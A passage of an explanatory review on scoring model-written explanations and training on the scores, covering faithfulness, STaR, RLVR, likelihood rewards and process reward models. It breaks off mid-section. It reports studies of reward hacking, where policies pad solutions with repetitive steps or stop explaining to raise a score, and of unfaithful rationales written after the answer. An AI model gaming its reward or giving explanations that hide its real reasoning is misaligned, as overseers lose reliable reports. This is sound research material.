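# Scoring Model-Generated Explanations Automatically and Training on the Scores

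## Explanations, scores and how a score is used in training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write explanations as well as answers. A model may show its working before it answers, justify the answer afterwards, or describe why it behaved in some way. People read these explanations to check a result or decide how much to rely on the model. Developers also train models on them, and because a training run uses far more text than anyone could read, they need a program to score each explanation. What the model learns then depends on the score. Researchers disagree about what the score should measure, and much of the disagreement comes from using "good" for several properties that don't always occur together.

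### Explanation, rationale, chain of thought

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, starts from an old formula in which someone explains something to someone. In machine learning, the "something" is usually why an input received a certain label. Some explanations in the review only highlight words of the input. Language models write free-text explanations, which can include facts that the input lacks. Here, an explanation is any text in which a model gives reasons why an answer is right or why the model behaved as it did, and a rationale is an explanation attached to one particular answer. "Rationale" first meant highlighted input words, and Wiegreffe and Marasović report that some researchers avoid the term because it implies human-like intent.

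A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it gives its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which used the method mainly to improve answers, since a model that writes out intermediate steps can spend more computation on problems that need more steps. Using the steps as an explanation was secondary. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a coherent chain may still justify an answer that the model reached in some other way.

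A model's explanation can influence its answer only if the model writes the explanation first, and even then it may not. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried both orders with the small networks of the time. Their dataset adds human-written reasons to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Explaining first lowered label accuracy from 84.0% to 81.6% but raised the share of correct explanations from 35% to 50%. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since the researchers had tuned the answer-first system for label accuracy alone.

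### Four properties that come apart

A small sum shows how explanations of the same answer can differ. Pens cost £2 for three; what do 12 cost? Here are four explanations of the right answer, £8:

- (A) "12 pens are 4 groups of three; 4 × £2 = £8."
- (B) "12 − 4 = 8, so £8."
- (C) "£8, because that is the price of 12 pens."
- (D) The words of A, from a model that took £8 from a note in the prompt and would have answered differently without it.

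An explanation is correct for the task if its statements are true and support the answer. A meets both conditions. B fails the second, because its subtraction is accurate but has nothing to do with the price of pens. C contains no false statement, but it gives no reason for the answer either. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call such an explanation vacuous because it only joins the question to the answer, and they note that models commonly produce them.

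Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct and whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility also varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay person while a doctor sees its flaw. Similarly, a child who has not yet learned about proportions might accept B.

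*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A and D differ only in faithfulness. Because their words are identical, any score computed from the question and the text alone must be the same for both. Telling them apart requires further evidence about the model, such as its answer when the note is removed. B describes a bad method, but it is faithful if the model did subtract 4 from 12. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a passage in which Camburu makes the same distinction between describing how a model decided and giving a valid argument for the task.

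Jacovi and Goldberg add that human readers cannot rate faithfulness, because readers who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They consider it dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. For example, a judge might see a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assume that the program made its prediction for the reasons given.

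The last property is usefulness, meaning whether a reader does better at a task with the explanation than without it. Usefulness is not a test of faithfulness, as a counterexample from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users will trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong as a general rule. D teaches a pupil how to price pens just as well as A does, but reading D would leave an engineer worse off if they wanted to know whether the model copies from notes in its prompt.

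### Four uses of a score in training

If a program can score each explanation, the simplest way to use the scores is to drop the explanations that score badly. While building e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues compared each human-written explanation with a list of empty templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and flagged any that was fewer than ten edits away from a template. This caught 11% of the collection, which they sent back for rewriting. A filter of this kind would probably catch C. However, an explanation that barely passes the filter counts as much in training as an excellent one.

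A second use is to have the model write n candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This best-of-n selection doesn't change the model if it is only used when answering. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winners, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this procedure into generating, scoring and fine-tuning. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, measured the effect of selection alone on e-SNLI. When a scoring model picked among candidates, average quality rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 and the error rate fell from 28% to 15%. Selection can only choose from what the model already writes, so if all the candidates resemble B and C, the winner will too.

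Scores can also be used to sort candidates into pairs, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs, makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. A pair records only which text scored higher, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 yield the same pair as 0.52 and 0.51.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes DPO training meant to make models' explanations more consistent with their answers. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the averages were 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. Training for consistency therefore left plausibility almost unchanged, although with ratings this close to the maximum, the check could only have detected a loss. Sun points out that the preference pairs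 in this approach depend on a stand-in measure of faithfulness, and a model trained on them may still not describe its own computation.

The remaining use of a score is as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The policy writes a response, the scoring program returns a reward, and training makes the response's tokens more likely if the response did better than some baseline and less likely if it did worse. The advantage measures how much better or worse it did. For example, a reward of 0.6 makes the tokens more likely if the model usually gets 0.3, but less likely if it usually gets 0.9.

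Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy answers the same question several times and the other answers supply it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for the case where a program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. For example, a group of four responses to the pen question might contain A, B, C and a wrong one, "12 × £2 = £24". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared distance from the mean is 0.0625 for each reward of 1 and 0.5625 for the reward of 0. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433.

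| Response | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| "12 × £2 = £24" | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

Every token of a response carries the advantage of the whole response. Training therefore pushes up the subtraction in B with the same weight as the multiplication in A. Had the fourth response also ended in £8, all the rewards would have equalled the mean, all the advantages would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. (In practice GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

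Because of this division, rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 produce exactly the advantages in the table. GRPO can therefore make large updates from tiny differences in score, whether they reflect quality or noise. Algorithms that only subtract a baseline have the opposite problem, because tiny differences give the model little to learn from. Bailleux and colleagues used one of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a scoring model that gave 0.51 to a human-written explanation and 0.48 to a sentence about penguins and umbrellas. Training on its scores never converged. With a scoring model whose scores were more spread out, PPO reached an average quality of 4.1 out of 5 and an error rate of 9%, better than selection had achieved. Reinforcement learning also depends more heavily on the score than the other uses do, because the model keeps producing new text to be scored. It can learn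 to raise the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

### The first automatic score: overlap with a human explanation

The earliest scores came from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers compare a system's output with a human-written reference. BLEU counts the words and short runs of words in the output that also occur in the reference, and ROUGE is a family of similar counts. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) states the assumption behind these scores, which is that an explanation is more likely to be good the more words it shares with the reference. Datasets such as e-SNLI made the method easier to apply by supplying human explanations in bulk.

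BLEU failed as a measure of explanation quality on e-SNLI from the start. Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 for one human annotator's explanations measured against those of two others. But when the researchers graded the model's explanations by hand, 34.68% were correct, and they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task. One wrong explanation in their sample, from another of their models, would have been right with one of its 20 words changed. BLEU did rank their three models in the same order as hand grading, but the best model scored 27.58, well above the human figure, even though about a third of its explanations were wrong.

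The pen example shows both kinds of error. Suppose the human reference is "Three pens cost £2, and 12 pens are four times as many, so they cost £8." The table gives the share of each explanation's words, and of its pairs of adjacent words, that also appear in the reference, ignoring arithmetic signs.

| Explanation | Words shared | Pairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 6 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
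| C | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| "Each pen is two thirds of a pound; multiply by twelve to get eight." | 0 of 14 | 0 of 13 |
| "Three pens cost £2, and 12 pens are six times as many, so they cost £8." | 15 of 16 | 13 of 15 |

A and B score the same when single words are compared, and differently when pairs of words are compared. Even with pairs, a good explanation that uses other words scores zero, and a false explanation gets nearly full marks.

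Later scores compare meanings. BERTScore, for example, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context (an embedding) and measures how close the embeddings of the two texts are. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, found that embedding scores agreed with human ratings better than word overlap did. The agreement was still weak in *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explaining answers about images. People rated 3,566 generated explanations, and the best automatic score, BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.293 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On questions about film scenes, whose answers can be explained in many ways, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant relation to the ratings.

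A better similarity measure would not fix this, because two good explanations can differ in substance. *e-ViL* gives the example of a girl in a photograph who is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal". Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that for subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, a single reference makes one valid opinion the standard for all.

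The references may also be poor. *WT5?!* (2020) quotes a human explanation from CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions. The question was what one fills with ink to print, and the entire explanation was "health complications". Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and judged that 88% added no background knowledge. Human explanations can also do badly on other automatic measures.

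### Five views of a good explanation

Most later scores don't use a human reference, and they rest on five different views of what makes an explanation good. The first is that a correct final answer is the best available sign of good reasoning, so a program need only check the answer. The second is that reasoning can go wrong on the way to a right answer, so each step needs its own check. The third leaves the whole explanation to a judge, a model prompted or trained to rate it. The fourth is that an explanation is good if it helps a reader or a learner reach the answer. The fifth is that an explanation is good if someone who has read it can predict what the model that wrote it will do, including on questions the model has not yet faced. For each view, the test on the pens example is which of A, B, C and D receive different scores.

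## First view: a correct answer is the best score for the reasoning behind it

The simplest way to score a piece of reasoning is to ignore how it reads and check the answer at the end. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this outcome reward as

R(y, y*) = 1 if y ≡ y*, and 0 otherwise

where y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer and ≡ means that the two are equivalent, as "8/5" and "1.6" are. For computer code, the program runs a set of tests instead. Such checks cost little and give the same result every time. They do have to recognise the answer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method brittle because a model may solve a problem but format the answer in an unexpected way.

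Nobody has to define good reasoning in advance, so an unusual solution can earn full marks. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, give the example of a van carrying 180 bottles: 40 of cider, 80 of beer and the rest a mixture. The driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The human solution works out each kind separately and adds 20, 40 and 30, while the model simply halved 180. An overlap score would mark the model down for this, but both solutions reach 90. (The example is a favourable one. When the model took far fewer steps than the human solution, it had usually made a mistake and reached the right answer by accident.)

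In reinforcement learning, the outcome reward also leaves no learned scorer to exploit. When the reward comes from comparing two numbers, the wording of the rationale cannot change the result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, see a risk of reward hacking even in models that only judge whether two answers match.

### STaR: training on rationales that reach the right answer

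STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, rests on the assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones. Zelikman and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The method is a loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right.
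3. If the answer is wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. Keep this one if it ends in the correct answer, but delete the hint from the stored prompt.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model. Stop when accuracy no longer rises.

The researchers call step 3 rationalisation. They added it because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it gets wrong and stops improving once it solves no new ones. They also noted that the filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, since a rationale with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the update.

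The table shows percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0% accuracy that others had reached by fine-tuning a model 30 times larger on answers alone. The rationales may have improved too. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. They also preferred it to the human rationale from CoS-E, but Zelikman and colleagues attributed that to the poor quality of the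 human rationales. The evaluation was small and measured how well a rationale seemed to justify an answer that the crowdworkers already knew to be correct.

### Writing a rationale backwards from the answer

Rationalisation produces explanations like D in the pens example. Suppose the model answers £24. STaR then puts £8 in the prompt, and the model writes out A's working. Like D, the rationale is correct but unfaithful, since the model gave a different answer without the hint. STaR removes the hint from the stored prompt, so nothing in the training data distinguishes this rationale from one that the model wrote unaided.

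It is harder to say how this affects the trained model, which must write rationales without a hint. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR beat fine-tuning on answers alone, which suggests that the rationales help the model answer. But that result is an average, so it doesn't establish that any particular rationale is faithful. They acknowledge that a model that chooses an answer first and justifies it afterwards could give unbiased-looking reasons for biased choices.

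Some of the rationales did not support the answer. In one question, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale argues that people wait for flights at airports, then concludes that he is at a train station. That was the correct option, so a check of the answer alone accepts the rationale. Such mismatches appeared when training included hinted examples, and the model seems to have learned to copy the hint regardless of its rationale.

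Rationalisation supplied STaR with data for only 8.5% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA and 0.5% in GSM8K. Researchers still use the technique when a strong model, the teacher, writes training data for a weaker student. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) showed a teacher the correct answer and asked for several different rationales. A student trained on them averaged 57.6% on seven text benchmarks, against 41.8% for a student trained on the teacher's ordinary rationales. The extra variety may account for much of that gain. For this purpose, as with D, the rationales don't need to be faithful to the teacher.

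### From filtering to RLVR

A simpler version of STaR drops the hint, samples several solutions to each question and keeps those with the right answer. This is rejection sampling with the answer as the score, and it worked badly for Zelikman and colleagues. When they sampled more varied rationales, more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and the model's written arithmetic became meaningless.

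Stronger models have done better when trained on solutions with correct answers. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that already scored 80.5% on GSM8K. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and trained on the correct ones. Accuracy peaked at 86.6% in the third round and ended at 85.8%. Training on one random solution per problem, right or wrong, reduced accuracy to 73.2%, although that run also had far less data (about 7,500 solutions in the first round, against 47,000). Checking the steps as well as the answer raised accuracy to 91.0%, so on this task the answer was a useful score but not the best available.

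Developers apply the same filter to a teacher's reasoning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, keeping only rationales with correct answers raised the student's average to 44.7%, a gain of two to three points depending on the baseline. The gain may be small partly because a good teacher gives few wrong answers to remove.

RLVR uses the answer check as a reward in reinforcement learning. The main difference from STaR is that RLVR also trains on wrong answers. STaR discards "12 × £2 = £24", whereas GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73 in the earlier example and makes it less likely. Zhou and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Tülu, all from 2024 and early 2025, with showing how much this kind of training improves reasoning. In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues described reinforcement learning on the correctness of final answers as the predominant way to train chains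 of thought, in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*.

Some researchers have extended the method to questions without a reference answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own arithmetic problems and rewarded the answer it gave most often. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%. However, if the model usually makes the same mistake, this reward will reinforce it.

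### Answers that no program can check

Many questions in law, medicine or history have a phrase or paragraph as their reference answer, and a correct response may use different words. Another model can compare the two, but that brings back a learned scorer. The alternative is to measure how probable the reference answer becomes once the model has written its rationale.

The policy first writes a rationale r for the question x. The training program removes the policy's own answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each token of y*. Multiplying these gives p(y* | x, r), the probability of the whole reference answer given the question and the rationale. The reward is either this probability or its logarithm:

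reward = log p(y* | x, r)

VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses the probability itself as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, this is the outcome reward with some of the noise removed. Suppose that, after a certain rationale, the model gives the correct answer, "£8", seven times in ten. The outcome reward is 1 those seven times and 0 the other three, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised a model with 8 billion parameters from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training the same model with a second model checking its answers raised it to 65.9%. The two methods were level on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the main gain is that training no longer needs a second model. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers shorter than seven tokens.

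The logarithm makes a large difference when probabilities are small. Raising the probability of the reference answer from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.09 to VeriFree's reward but 2.3 to the logarithm. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, justify the logarithmic reward with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log p(y* | x) = log E[p(y* | x, r)] ≥ E[log p(y* | x, r)]

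Here E is the average over the rationales the policy might write. If two equally likely rationales give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the right side is −1.20. Raising the average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the model's overall chance of giving the reference answer. The paper's method, JEPO, brings this bound closer to the true value by averaging over several rationales before taking the logarithm. On MATH, a set of competition problems, JEPO did about as well on test questions as reinforcement learning with an exact checker.

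Zhou and colleagues object that such methods also train the model to produce the reference answer after every rationale, however bad. If the rationale leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the model learns to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree also trains the model on the reference answer, but weights that part of the training by p(y* | x, r), so a rationale that makes the answer unlikely has little influence.

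RLPR, from Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected synonym doesn't ruin the score. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product five times smaller than 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no rationale at all. With the same base model of 7 billion parameters, the averages over seven benchmarks were:

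| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.9 |
| VeriFree, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 49.4 |
| Outcome reward from handwritten rules | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 53.6 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On MATH problems, when one of the models always chose its most probable token, it scored 56.8% with the logarithmic reward and 55.9% with the outcome reward. When it sampled its answers, it scored 44.2% with the logarithmic reward and 55.4% with the outcome reward. On mathematical proofs, whose reference answers are long, VeriFree's reward was practically zero and the models learned nothing from it. The logarithmic reward raised the probability of the reference proofs, but only as much as fine-tuning on those proofs with no rationales. In one model, the average rationale shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting,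 probably because the reference proof was likelier after a short rationale to begin with. This is awkward for a score of explanations, because the models raised it by ceasing to explain. This result may not be inevitable, since Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long and eventually beat fine-tuning without rationales.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithmic form of the reward because it can distinguish between responses that would get the same score from a reward of 1 or 0. It describes the reward as measuring how well the reasoning supports the answer "under the current policy", so the same rationale can get a different score after the model changes.

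### Why lucky reasoning should lose out

All four explanations in the pens example end in £8, so the outcome reward gives each of them 1. A likelihood reward can give them different scores, but may not rank them correctly. C could make "£8" very probable just by stating it, without giving a reason. D could outscore A while the note is in the prompt, because the note also makes £8 more probable.

Supporters of this view reply that training uses many questions, and that lucky reasoning fails on more of them than sound reasoning does. A model that always subtracts 4 gets the right price for 12 pens but gives £11 for 15 pens, which cost £10. D's model fails on questions that come without a note.

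Filtering rationales by whether their answers are correct removes guesses much faster than it removes shortcuts that usually work. Suppose half of a model's rationales use a sound method that is right 95% of the time, and half are guesses that are right 20% of the time. Of every 100 rationales, the filter keeps 47.5 sound ones and 10 guesses, so guesses fall from 50% to 17% of the data. If the model then reproduces that mixture, a second round reduces them to about 4%. But if the unsound method is a shortcut that works 90% of the time, the first round only reduces its share from 50% to 49%.

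The results from STaR fit this pattern. In multi-digit addition, faulty working almost always led to a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, guessing is right 20% of the time, and choosing the option closest in meaning to the question is right about 30% of the time. The filter let through rationales much like B and C on this dataset. For a question about what a small dog is barking up after a squirrel has run home, the rationale was "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Zelikman and colleagues also warn that STaR will amplify biases that help to answer a dataset's questions.

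The reply covers only mistakes that eventually produce a wrong answer, no matter how often current models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. An unfaithful rationale need not lead to any wrong answers. If a model silently picks the right answer and then writes out A's working, it earns full marks on every question, and testing it on more questions will not reveal that the rationale is unfaithful.

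## Second view: every step of the reasoning should be checked

Scoring each step can show where a solution went wrong, which an outcome reward cannot do because it gives the whole solution one mark. Step scores can also separate sound reasoning from luck, and a program can compute them before anyone knows the answer.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the problem of luck as a formula. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share α of its attempts, and sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Unsound reasoning gives the right answer with probability ε. The average outcome reward is then

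α + ε(1 − α)

If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, the average is 0.68. Training could raise it to 0.80 by making sound reasoning more common (α = 0.75) or by making unsound reasoning reach the correct answer more often (ε = 0.5). In an example Ye and colleagues give from their training data, the problem is to find the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the other two, but these pairs would not balance even if every coin were genuine. The rest of the solution depends on that weighing, yet the final answer, 2, is correct.

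Some tasks, such as proofs, produce only reasoning, with no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution. Language models don't seem to need the correct answer to find faults either. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four models look for faulty steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Even so, the models often missed the first error, locating it in 58% to 66% of cases without the answer.

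### The first step scores: ROSCOE and ReCEval

Before scoring anything, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, sorted the errors in model-written reasoning into nine types, such as faulty arithmetic, missing steps and repetition. They then built 18 scores from existing language tools. One of them measures how well the steps are grounded in the question:

grounding = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

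Here hᵢ is the embedding of step i, sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j of the question, and N is the number of steps. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the best matches for two steps have cosines of 0.8 and 0.4, the steps get 0.9 and 0.7, and the solution gets their average, 0.8. Golovneva and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the question and doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

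To detect contradictions, ROSCOE uses a classifier trained on the same kind of task as e-SNLI. The score is 1 minus the highest probability that any step contradicts an earlier one. Repetition scores are based on the two most similar steps, and coherence scores combine a grammar check with how well GPT-2, an early language model, predicts the text. Scores based on similarity can miss false steps. In the pens example, "Each pen costs £2" is false, but it would probably get a high grounding score because it closely resembles the question.

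Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat reasoning as an informal proof. Their program splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. It also checks the conclusion against the question and all earlier conclusions. A separate score measures how much each step adds:

gainᵢ = log p(â | s₁, …, sᵢ) − log p(â | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

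where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the answer â after reading the steps so far. A step that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39. Repeating the step leaves the probability at 0.8 and gains nothing. Because â is whatever answer the model gave, a step towards a wrong answer also gains.

Prasad and colleagues tested both sets of scores on reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, using a correlation that equals 1 when a score perfectly separates faulty from sound reasoning. For invented facts, ReCEval reached 0.89 and ROSCOE 0.62. For steps repeated word for word, ReCEval reached 0.66 and ROSCOE 0.83. Real errors were much harder to detect. On GSM8K solutions that people had rated for overall quality, ReCEval reached 0.36 and ROSCOE 0.28. Using ReCEval to choose among 20 solutions from an older model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.3% to 20.5%.

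Researchers still use ROSCOE, but it may no longer distinguish well between models. When Ling and colleagues applied it to GSM8K solutions from four models released in 2025 and 2026, every grounding score was between 0.81 and 0.83.

### Process reward models and their labels

A process reward model (PRM) learns to score steps from labelled examples. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the score of step i is

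rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

where p is the problem and τ₁ to τᵢ are the steps so far. The usual training loss for scores between 0 and 1 is

loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

with a label yᵢ of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Giving a good step 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while giving it 0.1 adds 2.30. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before scoring it, which makes the score easier to inspect but slower to produce.

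The labels can come from people. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 of them for solutions to MATH problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). To save effort, they prioritized wrong solutions that looked convincing (Pan, Liang and Lin, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). With the resulting PRM, they solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems.

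Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, using their large PRM instead of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Models trained on step labels did better than models trained on one label per solution, whether that label came from the large PRM or from a check of the final answer, and this held for every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Among models trained on one label per solution, those using the PRM's labels did better than those using the answer check. Lightman and colleagues named solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning as the main weakness of answer checking, but thought that MATH might exaggerate the problem.

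Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with an estimate. A program takes a partial solution, has a model continue it several times, and counts how many continuations end in the right answer. A soft label is the fraction that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model continues three possible first steps of the pens problem eight times each:

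| First step | Continuations ending in £8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 pens are 4 groups of three." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "Each pen costs £2." | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| "12 − 4 = 8." | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |

The hard label marks the false second step as correct because one continuation fixed the error. The soft label gives that step a low score but gives a high score to the irrelevant subtraction from B, since a model that has just written "8" is likely to conclude "so £8". A human labeller would reject that conclusion. Labels of this kind depend on final answers, so luck can still affect a score that was meant to exclude it.

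Pan and colleagues make the same criticism, that a continuation can reach the right answer by an invalid route. They add that the labels are least accurate for early steps and that the method takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. OmegaPRM, a later method that Liu and colleagues describe, reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error.

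Continuation labels also differ from human labels because they record whether a step is likely to lead to success, rather than whether the step itself is correct. For example, a step that restates the question is correct but brings the solution no closer. DuaShepherd, another method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, trains a PRM to predict both correctness and future success, which worked better than predicting future success alone.

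Despite these faults, the estimated labels were good enough to improve models. Using *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM as a step-by-step reward in PPO raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its checker writes an assessment of a solution and predicts whether the outcome is correct, but is rewarded only for the accuracy of that prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so training on the prediction also improves the checking. This argument holds only if the outcome depends on whether the steps are valid. On B, a checker that dismissed the subtraction and predicted that the answer was wrong would lose its reward.

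### From step scores to one number

To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. ROSCOE's contradiction score and ReCEval both follow the worst step, on the principle that one bad step ruins an argument. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that the steps are correct. Others take the mean. The choice can reverse a ranking:

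| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps: 0.95, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, with 7 more steps at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 20 steps, all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The product ranks the short solution with a doubtful step above the long solution without one, because every step lowers the score. The mean has the opposite fault, since padding a doubtful solution with safe steps raises its score. The minimum avoids both problems here, but one mistakenly low step score can give a good solution a low overall score. The minimum can also be too strict when the scores measure how much information each step adds. Prasad and colleagues found that only 73% of human-written solutions gained information at every step.

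The result also depends on what counts as a step. Ye and colleagues start a new step at each line break. Prasad and colleagues compared three step sizes by how well ReCEval detected swapped terms. The correlation was 0.38 when each sentence was a step, 0.28 when each claim was a step, and 0.13 when the whole solution was one step.

### Filtering with process scores instead of adding them

Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. A PRM is itself a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on its scores can exploit its systematic errors.

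Ye and colleagues saw this happen when they added the mean step score to the outcome reward. The policy's solutions grew longer, with repetitive steps that raised the mean as the padding did in the table above. The policy was less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone.

Their alternative, PROF, uses the PRM only to decide which responses to train on:

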